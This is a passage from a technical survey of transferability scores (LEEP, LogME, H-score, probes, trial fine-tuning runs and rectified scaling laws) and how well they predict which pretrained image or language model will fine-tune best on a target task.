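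However, relative accuracy is also biased toward tasks with many classes. A perfect classifier on a two-class task has a relative accuracy of 1, while one that is right 10% of the time on a hundred-class task has a relative accuracy of 9. The maximum for $K$ classes is $K-1$, the same as for H-score. A score that only counted classes would do very well in this test, so the near-perfect correlations of H-score and LogME are weak evidence that they measure transfer.

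Dividing by the error rate of random guessing instead of its accuracy avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

This is the share of the errors made by guessing that the model avoids. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, whatever the number of classes. For the hundred-class example, it is only 0.09.

The same paper has better evidence for H-score, from tests in which every task had five classes and 50 images per class. With the number of classes fixed, ordinary and relative accuracy give the same correlations. On CIFAR100, H-score with shrinkage had a correlation of 0.81 for VGG19 and 0.87 for ResNet-50, and LogME had 0.85 and 0.83. LEEP's correlations were lower, at 0.65 and 0.68, but it was still clearly useful.

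### Ways to normalise a score

A score needs a common zero point before it can compare tasks, and often a common unit as well. Here are two normalisations of LEEP on four invented tasks:

| Task and model | LEEP | LEEP plus label entropy | Share of entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes, useless model | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classes in a ratio of 9 to 1, useless model | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
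| Two equal classes, good model | −0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Ten equal classes, good model | −0.80 | 1.50 | 0.65 |

Adding the label entropy to LEEP gives the amount by which the source predictions reduce uncertainty about the label, so every useless model scores 0. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use the same kind of difference to compare datasets for one model. They fine-tune the model once with the real inputs and once with blank ones, then subtract the real-input loss from the blank-input loss on held-out examples. By this measure, SNLI is easier than MultiNLI for the language model BERT, although the task in both datasets is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

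Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that BERT started to make wrong predictions at a similar level on three datasets, about 0.5 bits of information per example. This may not hold for tasks with many classes, because their datasets had only two or three. A probability of one half for the correct class corresponds to 0.58 bits with three equally common classes but 5.6 bits with a hundred.

Whether to add or subtract the entropy depends on what the score already measures and what it should predict. TransRate estimates information, so Huang and colleagues subtract the label entropy to make it comparable to a log-likelihood, which is closer to ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR100 tasks with 2 to 100 classes, the corrected score had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of a network pretrained on CIFAR10. LEEP's correlation was 0.98 without correction, while H-score and LogME both had −0.92.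 The number of classes also varied in this test, and tracking it probably explains much of TransRate's and LEEP's success.

Dividing by the entropy, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, gives the share of uncertainty that the predictions remove. This reverses the order of the two good models in the table, because the two-class model comes closer to determining the label even though the ten-class model provides more information. The share is the better guide to chance-corrected accuracy, but it becomes unreliable if one class is very rare, because the entropy is then close to 0. With 1% of examples in the smaller class, an error of 0.01 in LEEP changes the share by 0.18.

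Both methods assume that a useless model's LEEP is $-H(Y)$. On a small dataset it is usually higher, because LEEP fits its table to the same labels it then predicts. Shuffling the labels shows how large this effect is. The four-point example used to derive LEEP has six possible arrangements of two 1s and two 0s. LEEP is −0.47 for the real labels and averages −0.61 over all six, compared with −0.69 for guessing. If the baseline is −0.61 instead of −0.69, the share of uncertainty removed falls from 32% to 22%. One of the other five arrangements also reaches −0.47, so a score this high would occur by chance one time in three.

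The correction can differ greatly between tasks. If the source classifier is completely confident, LEEP equals NCE, and shuffled labels produce an average of roughly

$$\frac{(K-1)(S-1)}{2n}$$

units of spurious information, where $S$ is the number of source classes that occur. With 300 images and 11 source classes, this is 0.15 for a ten-class task but only 0.02 for a two-class task. Shuffling is cheap because the model's outputs stay the same.

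The number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeds the shuffled average is a misleading way to compare tasks with different dataset sizes. It measures the strength of the evidence that the predictions and labels are related at all, which grows with the size of the dataset. A very weak relationship on 100,000 images can therefore outrank a strong one on 100.

### Three meanings of difficulty

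Tran and colleagues define a task's hardness as the lowest loss that a model of a given type can reach. They estimate it by imagining transfer from a trivial task in which every example has the same label. NCE is then $-H(Y)$, so by their theorem the lowest loss is at most $H(Y)$. As they acknowledge, this estimate ignores the inputs. Recognising ten handwritten digits, which is easy, therefore counts as harder (entropy 2.30) than predicting coin flips from unrelated photographs (0.69), which is impossible.

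The lowest possible loss, or the highest possible accuracy, is also only one meaning of difficulty. A task can be difficult because its labels are noisy, because learning it takes many examples, or because training improves little on what the model can already do. These three invented two-class tasks come in a different order by each measure:

| Task | Best achievable accuracy | Examples needed to get close to it | Accuracy before training | Possible improvement |
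|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, noisy labels | 80% | 100 | 50% | 30 points |
| Complicated rule, clean labels | 99% | 50,000 | 50% | 49 points |
| Skill the model mostly has | 95% | 1,000 | 90% | 5 points |

The complicated rule is the easiest task by best achievable accuracy but the hardest by the number of examples needed. It also offers the largest improvement, but a user with only 500 examples might see almost none of it. Canatar and colleagues' learning-curve formula separates the first two measures, because it has one term for label noise and others for how quickly a kernel learns each part of the target. None of these terms includes the model's accuracy before training.

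Sorkhei and colleagues tested how well scores predict final accuracy and improvement across 12 target datasets. They measured improvement as the relative gain over the same network design trained from scratch, as in their comparison of designs, and applied the same formula to the scores. The table gives weighted Kendall correlations averaged over four pretraining datasets.

| | Final accuracy | Relative gain from pretraining |
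|---|---|---|
| Fewer classes | 0.55 | −0.63 |
| Similarity of source and target images | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| LogME | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| LEEP | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| PACTran | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Tasks with fewer classes had higher accuracy but gained less from pretraining. Similarity between the source and target images predicted the gain fairly well, even though it correlated negatively with accuracy. Nearest neighbours had an advantage in the last column because the nearest-neighbour score is an accuracy, so the formula means the same thing for the prediction and the result.

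### Receptive tasks and languages

Some targets may improve more than others whatever the model trains on. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues call this receptivity in *Donors and Recipients* (2025). They used nine language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and four multiple-choice tests, each in 11 languages. They trained each model with LoRA on at most 300 examples from one test in one language, then measured the change in its score on all the others.

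The target explained more of the variation in these changes than the training data or the model did. For transfer between languages on the same test, the target accounted for 75% of the variance, the training data for 9% and the model for 4%. For transfer between tests in the same language, the shares were 49%, 2% and 9%. On average, Spanish gained 2.1 percentage points and Italian 1.7 from training in other languages, compared with 0.8 for Hindi and 0.6 for Bengali. Gains also tended to be larger between languages with similar grammar.

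Dymkiewicz and colleagues conclude that broad tiers of languages are stable across models but the order within each tier is not. For each source, they ranked the targets by each model's gain and compared the rankings between models. The median Kendall correlation was 0.03 across languages and 0.11 across tests, which is low enough to cast doubt on even the tiers. If every model placed Hindi and Bengali last among ten languages and ordered the rest at random, the average correlation would be 0.36. The tiers therefore seem to describe averages over many models and training runs, and they predict a single model's results poorly.

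The 75% figure probably also overstates the role of language. Average gains ranged from 0.6 to 2.1 points across languages but from about 0 to 3.9 across tests, so much of the target's share likely comes from differences between the tests. The target's share was 52% within Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test where only the language varies.

A test's receptivity also depended heavily on the type of training, as these average gains in percentage points show:

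| Target test | After training on the same test in another language | After training on another test in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.91 | −0.10 |
| Global-MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.69 | 2.78 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.03 | 0.52 |

TruthfulQA was the most receptive test in the first column and the least receptive in the second. A single receptivity value per task would not show this difference, and neither would a score based only on the model and the target data. Gains in percentage points also depend on the starting score, since a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 points. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of improvement could change the significance of their results.

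## Why frozen features mispredict full fine-tuning

No score computed from frozen features measures how much a model will improve in training. LogME, H-score and similar scores instead rely on an unstated premise: the model whose features suit the target task best before fine-tuning will still be best after it. Let $P_m$ be the accuracy of the best head on model $m$'s frozen features, and $\Delta_m$ the further gain from training the body too. The final accuracy is then $G_m = P_m+\Delta_m$, and a model that starts ahead stays ahead if

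$$P_1-P_2 > \Delta_2-\Delta_1.$$

Features can change a lot during fine-tuning without changing the models' ranking, as long as the gains are similar. However, fine-tuning also shrinks the differences between models. Suppose linear heads on two models' frozen features have error rates of 20% and 30%. If fine-tuning removes 80% of each model's errors, the order stays the same, but the gap falls from ten percentage points to two. If it removes only 70% of the first model's errors and still removes 80% of the second's, both models end at 6%.

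### Testing the premise

The evidence that frozen features predict fine-tuning success is strongest among models of a single design. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the self-supervised method SimCLR, pretrained ResNet-50 models for between 50 and 3,200 epochs and found an almost linear relation between linear-probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy. Longer pretraining seemed to help more when fine-tuning used only a small fraction of the labels, so the relation may depend on the amount of target data.

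There is similar evidence for comparing tasks. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied relations, which pair subjects with answers, such as countries with their capitals. It used random one-to-one mappings to make new relations from ones in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on them. All 11 models generalised better on a new relation if a linear probe could read the original answers from the pretrained model. The probe's success predicted generalisation better than the pretrained model's ability to recall those answers did. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also resembled the probe's predictions more than the pretrained model's, which suggests that fine-tuning builds on what is already linearly readable.

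*Feature Space Perturbation* (Khoba, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the usual pool of ImageNet networks in three ways. The table gives average weighted Kendall correlations over 11 datasets.

| | All weights trained | Last block and head | Head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFDA | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
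| NCTI | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The paper gives the first two averages as 0.59 and 0.47. On average, the scores did worst when only the head was trained. If changing features were their main problem, they should have done best there, because the features stay frozen. A likely reason is that fine-tuned networks in this pool rank in nearly the same order on every dataset, so a score can do well by favouring the generally strong networks. Predicting full fine-tuning well in this pool is therefore weak evidence for the premise.

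Khoba and colleagues also tested 12 self-supervised ResNet-50s, which differ only in their pretraining. The same five scores averaged 0.48 for full fine-tuning and 0.47 for head-only training. A simple linear discriminant classifier did much better, at 0.70 and 0.76 respectively. With the architecture fixed, a good measure of the frozen features predicted full fine-tuning almost as well as it predicted head-only training.

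### Information that a linear head cannot reach

The last layer may contain information about the classes in a form that a linear head can't use. Suppose four examples have the features $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the class depends on whether the two signs agree. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the H-score is 0 and no linear head can separate them. But the product of the two features does separate them, and the body could learn to compute something like it during fine-tuning. Another model with one weakly informative feature would get a higher H-score but might do worse after fine-tuning.

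Useful information may also be present only in earlier layers. Training a network to recognise objects anywhere in an image tends to remove their position from the last layer. Earlier layers still encode the position, and fine-tuning can pass it on to the head. This may be why linear probes did so badly when Renggli and colleagues used them to choose a network for locating a shape. Adding more layers to a score doesn't reliably solve the problem, since averaging LogME over four layers barely helped on Tang and colleagues' 3D scans.

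### How far the weights move

Two networks can have identical features and still respond differently to training. Suppose two layers with weights $w$ and $u$ compute a single feature, $\phi(x)=uwx$. Network P has $u=w=1$, and network Q has $u=10$ and $w=0.1$. Both compute $\phi(x)=x$, so every frozen-feature score is the same for both. A small gradient step on one example changes the feature by about

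$$-\eta\,g\,(u^2+w^2)\,x^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature. The factor $u^2+w^2$ is 2 for P and about 100 for Q, so Q's feature moves 50 times as far.

Choosing a learning rate for each network can compensate for part of this difference. The standard ImageNet test searches rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, so two networks' best rates can differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The reference ranking therefore compares networks whose weights may have moved by very different amounts.

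*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* gives an upper limit on this movement for squared error. If $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights $w_0$, then after training for a time $t$,

$$\|w_t-w_0\|\ \le\ 2LE\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is the size of the initial error on the training data, and $L$ limits how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. Without the penalty, the right-hand side becomes $2LEt$ and grows throughout training. The time $t$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of update steps. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, ten times as many images means ten times as many steps, which raises the bound tenfold. A frozen-feature score doesn't include the learning rate or the number of steps, and it uses the target data only to evaluate the unchanged features.

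### When fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets that each include test images from a different distribution, such as sketches instead of photographs. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on images like those used for training (85% vs. 83%), but lower accuracy on the different images (59% vs. 66%).

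Suppose, for example, that the correct output is $2(x_1+x_2)$ and the pretrained feature is $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The head multiplies this feature by a weight $v$. Every training input has $x_2=0$. A linear probe trains only $v$, so it finds $v=2$, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together and, with very small steps, ends at $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$. Their product is 2, so the training error is zero. But $b_2$ is still 1, because its gradient is zero on every training example. For the new input $(0,1)$, the fine-tuned model predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

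Stopping early does not help, because $v$ is even smaller earlier in training. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. They propose training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning all the weights. In the example, the probe leaves no error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In their experiments, this method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and average accuracy was one percentage point higher on images like the fine-tuning data and ten points higher on images unlike it.

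Distortion probably explains few of the failures in standard tests, because their training and test images usually come from the same dataset. It matters more to a user whose new images will differ from the labelled ones. Even then, ordinary fine-tuning can beat a linear probe if the pretrained features are mediocre or the two sets of images differ only slightly.

### When small updates are enough

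A network's starting point is most informative when fine-tuning barely changes how its outputs respond to its weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, call this kernel behaviour and define it by two conditions:

$$f(x;w_t)-f(x;w_{t-1})\approx\nabla f(x;w_{t-1})\cdot(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

$$\nabla f(x;w_t)\approx\nabla f(x;w_0).$$

When each update changes the output almost linearly and the output's gradients stay close to their pretrained values, the tangent kernel describes the whole of fine-tuning. This kernel consists of inner products of those gradients.

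Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 text classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They turned each task into a similar problem. For a film review, for instance, the model fills a blank after the text with a word such as "great" or "terrible". In theory, if the pretrained model is already nearly right on such a problem, it needs only a small change. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. These are the accuracies for four tasks with 64 examples per class:

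| Task | Full fine-tuning | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Question types (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The wording of the prompt seems to matter. The prompt for the question-type task was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. On six tasks that the kernel could solve with a prompt, replacing the prompt with a new classification head widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from at most about 3 points to as much as 16.

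The learning rate matters too. The tangent kernel performed well on news topics, but ordinary fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not show kernel behaviour on them. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have produced it, but they used a larger one because it gave the best accuracy in their search. Choosing the learning rate for accuracy can therefore take a model out of the range in which its starting point predicts the result.

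The threshold for fixed gradients was lenient, because it allowed an average relative change in the kernel's entries of up to 2, and an entry that nearly triples would still pass. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports more recent evidence that a language model's tangent kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. This measure ignores changes in overall scale, which affect only the speed of learning. However, the largest eigenvalues dominate it. If a kernel has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and the smaller one grows to 10, the cosine similarity is still 0.996, but the model learns along the corresponding eigenvector ten times as fast.

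Kernel-like behaviour during fine-tuning supports gradient-based scores more than scores based on last-layer features, because the tangent kernel also includes the effect of changing the layers below the head. The experiments with RoBERTa-base used only one pretrained model, so they don't test whether fine-tuning preserves the ranking of several models.

### Correcting the scores with perturbations or gradients

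Khoba and colleagues try to improve existing scores by making the classes harder to separate before calculating them. Their method first moves every example away from the centre $c$ of its class:

$$x \leftarrow x+\frac{x-c}{\|x-c\|}$$

It then moves the classes towards each other, depending on the distance between their centres and on their spread. The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would push well-separated classes apart. The method assumes that a good model's features should withstand this disturbance. The method raised the average correlation of the five scores from 0.60 to 0.71 for full fine-tuning, from 0.48 to 0.60 for the last block and head, and from 0.45 to 0.56 for the head alone. LogME gained the most of the five scores for full fine-tuning, from 0.54 to 0.70.

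The results were less consistent on individual datasets. For full fine-tuning on aircraft, the perturbation raised N-LEEP's correlation from −0.45 to 0.24 but lowered the Bhattacharyya score's from 0.42 to −0.11. On scenes, the correlations of N-LEEP and NCTI differed before the perturbation but were identical after it for all three ways of training. This suggests that the perturbation itself may largely determine the ranking.

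One possible reason is that the first step always has length 1, whatever the scale of the features. Model A's feature in the four-point example, $(2,1,-1,-2)$, becomes $(3,0,0,-3)$, and its H-score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the feature were ten times larger, it would contain the same information, but the H-score would fall only to 0.86. The perturbation also does not simulate fine-tuning, which usually draws the members of a class closer together.

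*On dataset transferability in medical image classification* adds an estimate of how the features will change. Its authors argue that a score based only on feature quality will tend to choose a model pretrained on the target dataset itself, even though pretraining on other data often gives better results. Their score has two parts:

- The first part measures feature quality. It learns a linear transformation that brings members of the same class together, then classifies each image by its five nearest neighbours.
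- The second part measures adaptability. It takes one gradient of a loss that rewards similar features within a class, and divides the gradient's size in the second convolutional layer by its size in the first.

The paper rescales both parts to run from 0 to 1 across the candidate models and multiplies them. (The text calls the result a sum, but the formula is a product.) A model that scores lowest on either part therefore gets an overall score of 0, however well it does on the other.

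The score was tested on choosing among ResNet-18s pretrained on different datasets, for 11 medical tasks with 100 training images per class. Its weighted Kendall correlation with fine-tuned performance averaged 0.52, compared with 0.41 for N-LEEP and 0.34 for LogME. It ranked first on eight tasks, but its lead over N-LEEP, LEEP, LogME and PARC was not statistically significant. The gradient part of the score helped on seven tasks and hurt on the three where the score did worse than the other scores.

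The score failed in a comparison of nine network designs, where most of its correlations were negative. After this result, the paper reversed both parts of the score, so that a smaller expected change and worse features counted as better, and it acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. Differences in layer size may be partly responsible for the failure, because they affect a ratio of gradient sizes. The second convolutional layer has about four times as many weights as the first in a ResNet-18, but 43 times as many in VGG11, another of the nine designs.

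It is also unclear whether a large change is a good sign, since a model may change a lot because it adapts easily or because its features were unsuitable. The medical score was originally higher for a relatively large gradient, whereas the weight-change score of Kazemi and colleagues is higher when the weights move less. Their score also compares only distributions of weights, so swapping the values of two weights would count as no change.

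### Equal scores, different responses to training

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, prove that current performance alone can't always predict improvement. Suppose two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) have the same current scores $c$, but the same training changes their abilities by $r$ and $r'$. A predictor that sees only the scores must give both the same forecast, $f(c)$. By the triangle inequality,

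$$\|r-r'\|\ \le\ \|r-f(c)\|+\|f(c)-r'\|,$$

so at least one of the two errors is half the difference or more. If one checkpoint gains 10 points and the other gains 2, the safest forecast is 6, which is wrong by 4 points for both.

The same argument applies to networks P and Q, because their frozen features are identical. Two real networks almost never have identical features, so the theorem doesn't rule out an accurate forecast from the full feature matrix. But a transferability score reduces that matrix to a single number, and very different models can have the same score. Models A and B, for example, both have an H-score of 0.9.

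The argument also extends to scores $T$ and $T'$ that are close but not equal. If the forecast changes by at most $k$ for each unit of score, the larger error is at least

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|r-r'\|-k\,|T-T'|\bigr).$$

The theorem does not show how much models with similar scores differ in practice, which only experiments can reveal.

### Four short trial trainings

Zhongxuan Liu and colleagues propose measuring how a checkpoint responds to training. They train four copies of it with LoRA, each for eight update steps on 32 examples from a different synthetic task: converting between data formats, applying two rules in sequence, rewriting symbols or summarising tables. Before and after training, they measure how well the model predicts held-out text in mathematics, code, science, reading and general writing. Four copies and five domains give 20 measures of change, which supplement the five measures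 of the checkpoint's current ability.

The aim is to predict how the same abilities will change after eight steps of training on real mathematics, code, science or reading examples. The direct method fits a linear map from the 20 changes to the five outcomes. The weighted method treats the response to real training as a weighted sum of the four trial responses. Both are fitted on other model families, without using any data from real training of the family being predicted.

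The researchers developed the methods on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, predicting each family from the other two. They then finalized their predictions for GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B before training those models on the real examples. Each family contributed 27 checkpoints. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error in standard deviations of the responses in the families used for fitting.

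| | Current abilities only | Trials, direct | Trials, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Mistral and OLMo | 9.99 | 7.77 | 7.78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The trials reduced squared error relative to the current-abilities baseline by 39% in development and by 71% to 78% on the two held-out families, but that baseline is weak. In development, predicting the average response of the other families, without any information about the checkpoint, gave an error of 7.90, almost as low as with the trials. The trials had a clearer advantage on GLM. A stronger average, taken from other families' checkpoints at the same stage of the same training sequence, had an error of 0.94 there.

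The weighted method assumes that the same weights apply to every family. This assumption failed for science training on GLM, where the method predicted the wrong direction for every clear change in ability. Four repetitions of the training confirmed the true direction for all 27 checkpoints, so noise was not the cause. Liu and colleagues therefore settled on a new rule before testing Granite. It used the direct method for code and science and the weighted method for mathematics and reading, and its error on Granite was 0.55. A later analysis of all five families rejected the assumption of shared weights for code, science and reading.

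The trials were less useful for deciding what to train on. Choosing among the four real training sets with the help of the trials lost 43% of the possible benefit on GLM and 22% on Granite, compared with 59% and 29% using current abilities alone. Using the average from matching checkpoints in other families lost slightly less, 41% and 21%, but a user could calculate that average only for a checkpoint with the same training history.

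The half-the-difference theorem also applies to the trials. Two checkpoints could respond identically to all four trials and still differ on the real task if it requires a kind of change that none of the trials produces. The study also predicts only the effect of eight update steps, which may be weak evidence about a model trained until it stops improving.

A short run on the real task may be an alternative that takes less compute. In development, Liu and colleagues also made predictions from the first two steps of the real training, with eight examples. The error was 8.07, only slightly higher than with the four trials, which take 32 steps in total. Even a user with four candidate tasks would need only eight steps, a quarter as many.

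## Choosing a pretrained language model

Most of the tests described so far used image networks, which give each image a single feature vector. A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so the user must choose which vectors to compute a score from. Many language tasks also have no fixed set of classes, and the candidate models usually differ in training text as well as size.

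### Getting features from text

Encoders such as BERT read a whole text at once, and people mostly use them for classification. The features are usually the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text, or the average of that layer's vectors over all tokens. In tasks that label individual words, such as finding names, each word is a separate example, and its features are the average of its tokens' vectors. Generative models read from left to right, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

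Text generation is harder to score because a summary or translation can have many correct wordings. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the older scores don't suit text generation because they rely on input features or a fixed set of labels. Treating each possible next token as a class would create tens of thousands of classes, and the candidates would not share the same classes because different models split text into different tokens.

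### LogME against practitioners

*Evidence > Intuition* (Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2022) tested LogME, the Bayesian evidence for a linear head, on seven encoders and ten datasets. Three encoders were general-purpose (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT), and the other four specialised in biomedical, clinical or scientific text, or in tweets. Six datasets required classifying texts, for example by news topic or by the sentiment of tweets about airlines. The other four required labelling words, for example with their grammatical role or as personal information in job advertisements.

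The researchers trained either the head alone or the whole encoder, and for classification they tried both the start marker and the average over tokens. LogME correlated positively with final performance in 30 of the 32 resulting set-ups. With averaged features and only the head trained, the Pearson correlation was above 0.8 on eight of the ten datasets. The correlations were generally lower after full fine-tuning. The start marker worked about as well as averaging.

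Bassignana and colleagues conclude that LogME picks the better of two encoders 71% of the time. They get this figure by converting a weighted Kendall correlation of 0.41 into a probability, but that conversion is valid only for the unweighted Kendall correlation. The 0.41 is also a value that 20 of the 32 set-ups exceeded, not the average correlation, so 71% is not a success rate over all the set-ups.

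Twelve language-processing practitioners also ranked the encoders. Their weighted Kendall correlations ranged from −0.54 to 1, compared with −0.20 to 1 for LogME, and were negative three times as often. The wider range is partly expected, because 12 people produce many more rankings than one score does. LogME tended to beat most of the practitioners even when one encoder obviously matched the domain. None of them was an expert on all the tasks, so the average of their rankings would have been a stronger baseline than the individual rankings.

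LogME did worse in two cases specific to text. The first was classifying the relation between two terms in a scientific abstract. The researchers put special markers around the terms, and these markers were not in the encoders' pretraining data, so the frozen features were poor predictors of what the encoders would learn. The second was labelling grammatical relations, where every fine-tuned encoder scored between 93 and 95, so there was little difference to predict. LEEP also had low correlations, but this is weak evidence against it because the encoders had no source classes and the researchers used the dimensions of the feature vector instead.

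### An early comparison of 14 methods

A year later, *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 methods on six encoders and eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Twelve of the methods, including H-score, LogME and PACTran, compare frozen features with the labels. The other two fine-tune one extra model on the target task and rank candidates by how similar their features are to that model's. These two work for any type of task because they don't use the labels to compare candidates.

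One of the similarity methods was very good at finding the best encoder. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position it gave the best encoder, was 0.94, compared with an average of 0.41 for random rankings. A method would score 0.94 if it ranked the best encoder first on seven tasks and second on the eighth. However, the similarity method's average Spearman correlation was only 0.45, and training the extra model took an average of 2.4 hours per task.

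Bai and colleagues recommend H-score as effective and fast. Before computing it, they reduced the number of features with principal component analysis. H-score needed this step because each encoder has 768 features and the smallest task has only 635 training examples.

This test is easy because three of the six encoders in the pool are compressed versions of the other three. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so a user could guess much of the ranking without computing a score. The study left text generation as an open problem.

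### Present ability and response to training

One shortcut for choosing a generative model is to prompt each candidate with the task and fine-tune the one that does best. Huang, Wei and Wang (2025) tested this in *DaMoC* on eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using PubMedQA (medical questions) and BillSum (summarizing legislation) as the target tasks. These figures are calculated from their published scores, which range from 0 to 1.

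| | PubMedQA | BillSum |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, before and after full fine-tuning | 0.25 | −0.62 |
| Spearman correlation, full fine-tuning and LoRA | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Average gain from full fine-tuning | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Best minus worst model after full fine-tuning | 0.017 | 0.018 |

On BillSum, Phi-3-small was the best model before fine-tuning and the worst after it. On PubMedQA, Llama3.1-8B rose from last to second. Adding one or two worked examples to the prompt did not make the ranking before fine-tuning a reliable predictor of the ranking after it. The choice of model mattered much less than whether it was fine-tuned, since even the worst fine-tuned model performed far better than the best model without fine-tuning. The PubMedQA ranking also depended on the fine-tuning method. Phi-3-small came first with full fine-tuning and last with LoRA, although all eight models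 were within 0.006 of each other with LoRA.

Huang and colleagues fine-tune smaller versions of the candidate models on less data. They select a subset of the examples, shorten the texts by about half and remove about a quarter of each model's layers. They report that this finds the best model in about a twentieth of the usual training time. Keeping only 5% of the examples led to more wrong choices.

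Predicting a model's present ability is a different problem from predicting fine-tuning success, but it is useful during pretraining, when developers want to test checkpoints often without using much compute. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, train a small transformer to predict whether a checkpoint will answer a question correctly, so the checkpoint doesn't have to generate the answer. Each layer of this probe receives the vectors from the corresponding layer of the checkpoint. The training labels are success rates over several attempts per question.

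On a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 over six benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong. A linear probe and a prediction based on the model's loss both reached 0.58. With only the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, the probe reached 0.77. Testing a checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47. A probe trained early in pretraining still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

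These results do not show that the probe can compare checkpoints. It could get a high AUROC just by learning which questions are hard for every checkpoint, and this would carry over to later ones. When Zhichen Liu and colleagues added noise to a checkpoint's weights, its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, and AUROC barely changed.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not identify the best model to fine-tune, because two models with equal scores can respond differently to training. Zhongxuan Liu and colleagues proved this before turning to trial runs. The methods below try to predict the results of training.

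### Extrapolating from small fine-tuning runs

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on subsets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. Scaling laws, the formulas that describe how loss falls with more data, usually have a form like

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and the other quantities are constants fitted to each model and task. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this curve is steepest at the start and can only flatten. The measured curves often began almost flat and became steeper before settling into a nearly straight line. The rectified scaling law allows for this by adding a term to the denominator:

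$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D_l+D^{\beta}}+E$$

Lin and colleagues call $D_l$ the pre-learned data size, because it represents what the model already knows about the task from pretraining. The first few examples add little to this knowledge, so the loss hardly changes. Take $B=2000$, $D_l=1000$, $\beta=0.8$ and $E=1$:

| Examples | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 1.53 | 1.11 |

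The name is slightly misleading, because $D_l$ is added to $D^\beta$ and not to $D$. Training needs $D_l^{1/\beta}$ examples, about 5,600 here, to remove half of the loss that it can remove. The new law fit the measured curves with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the old one. Both laws have four constants, so the better fit does not come from extra flexibility.

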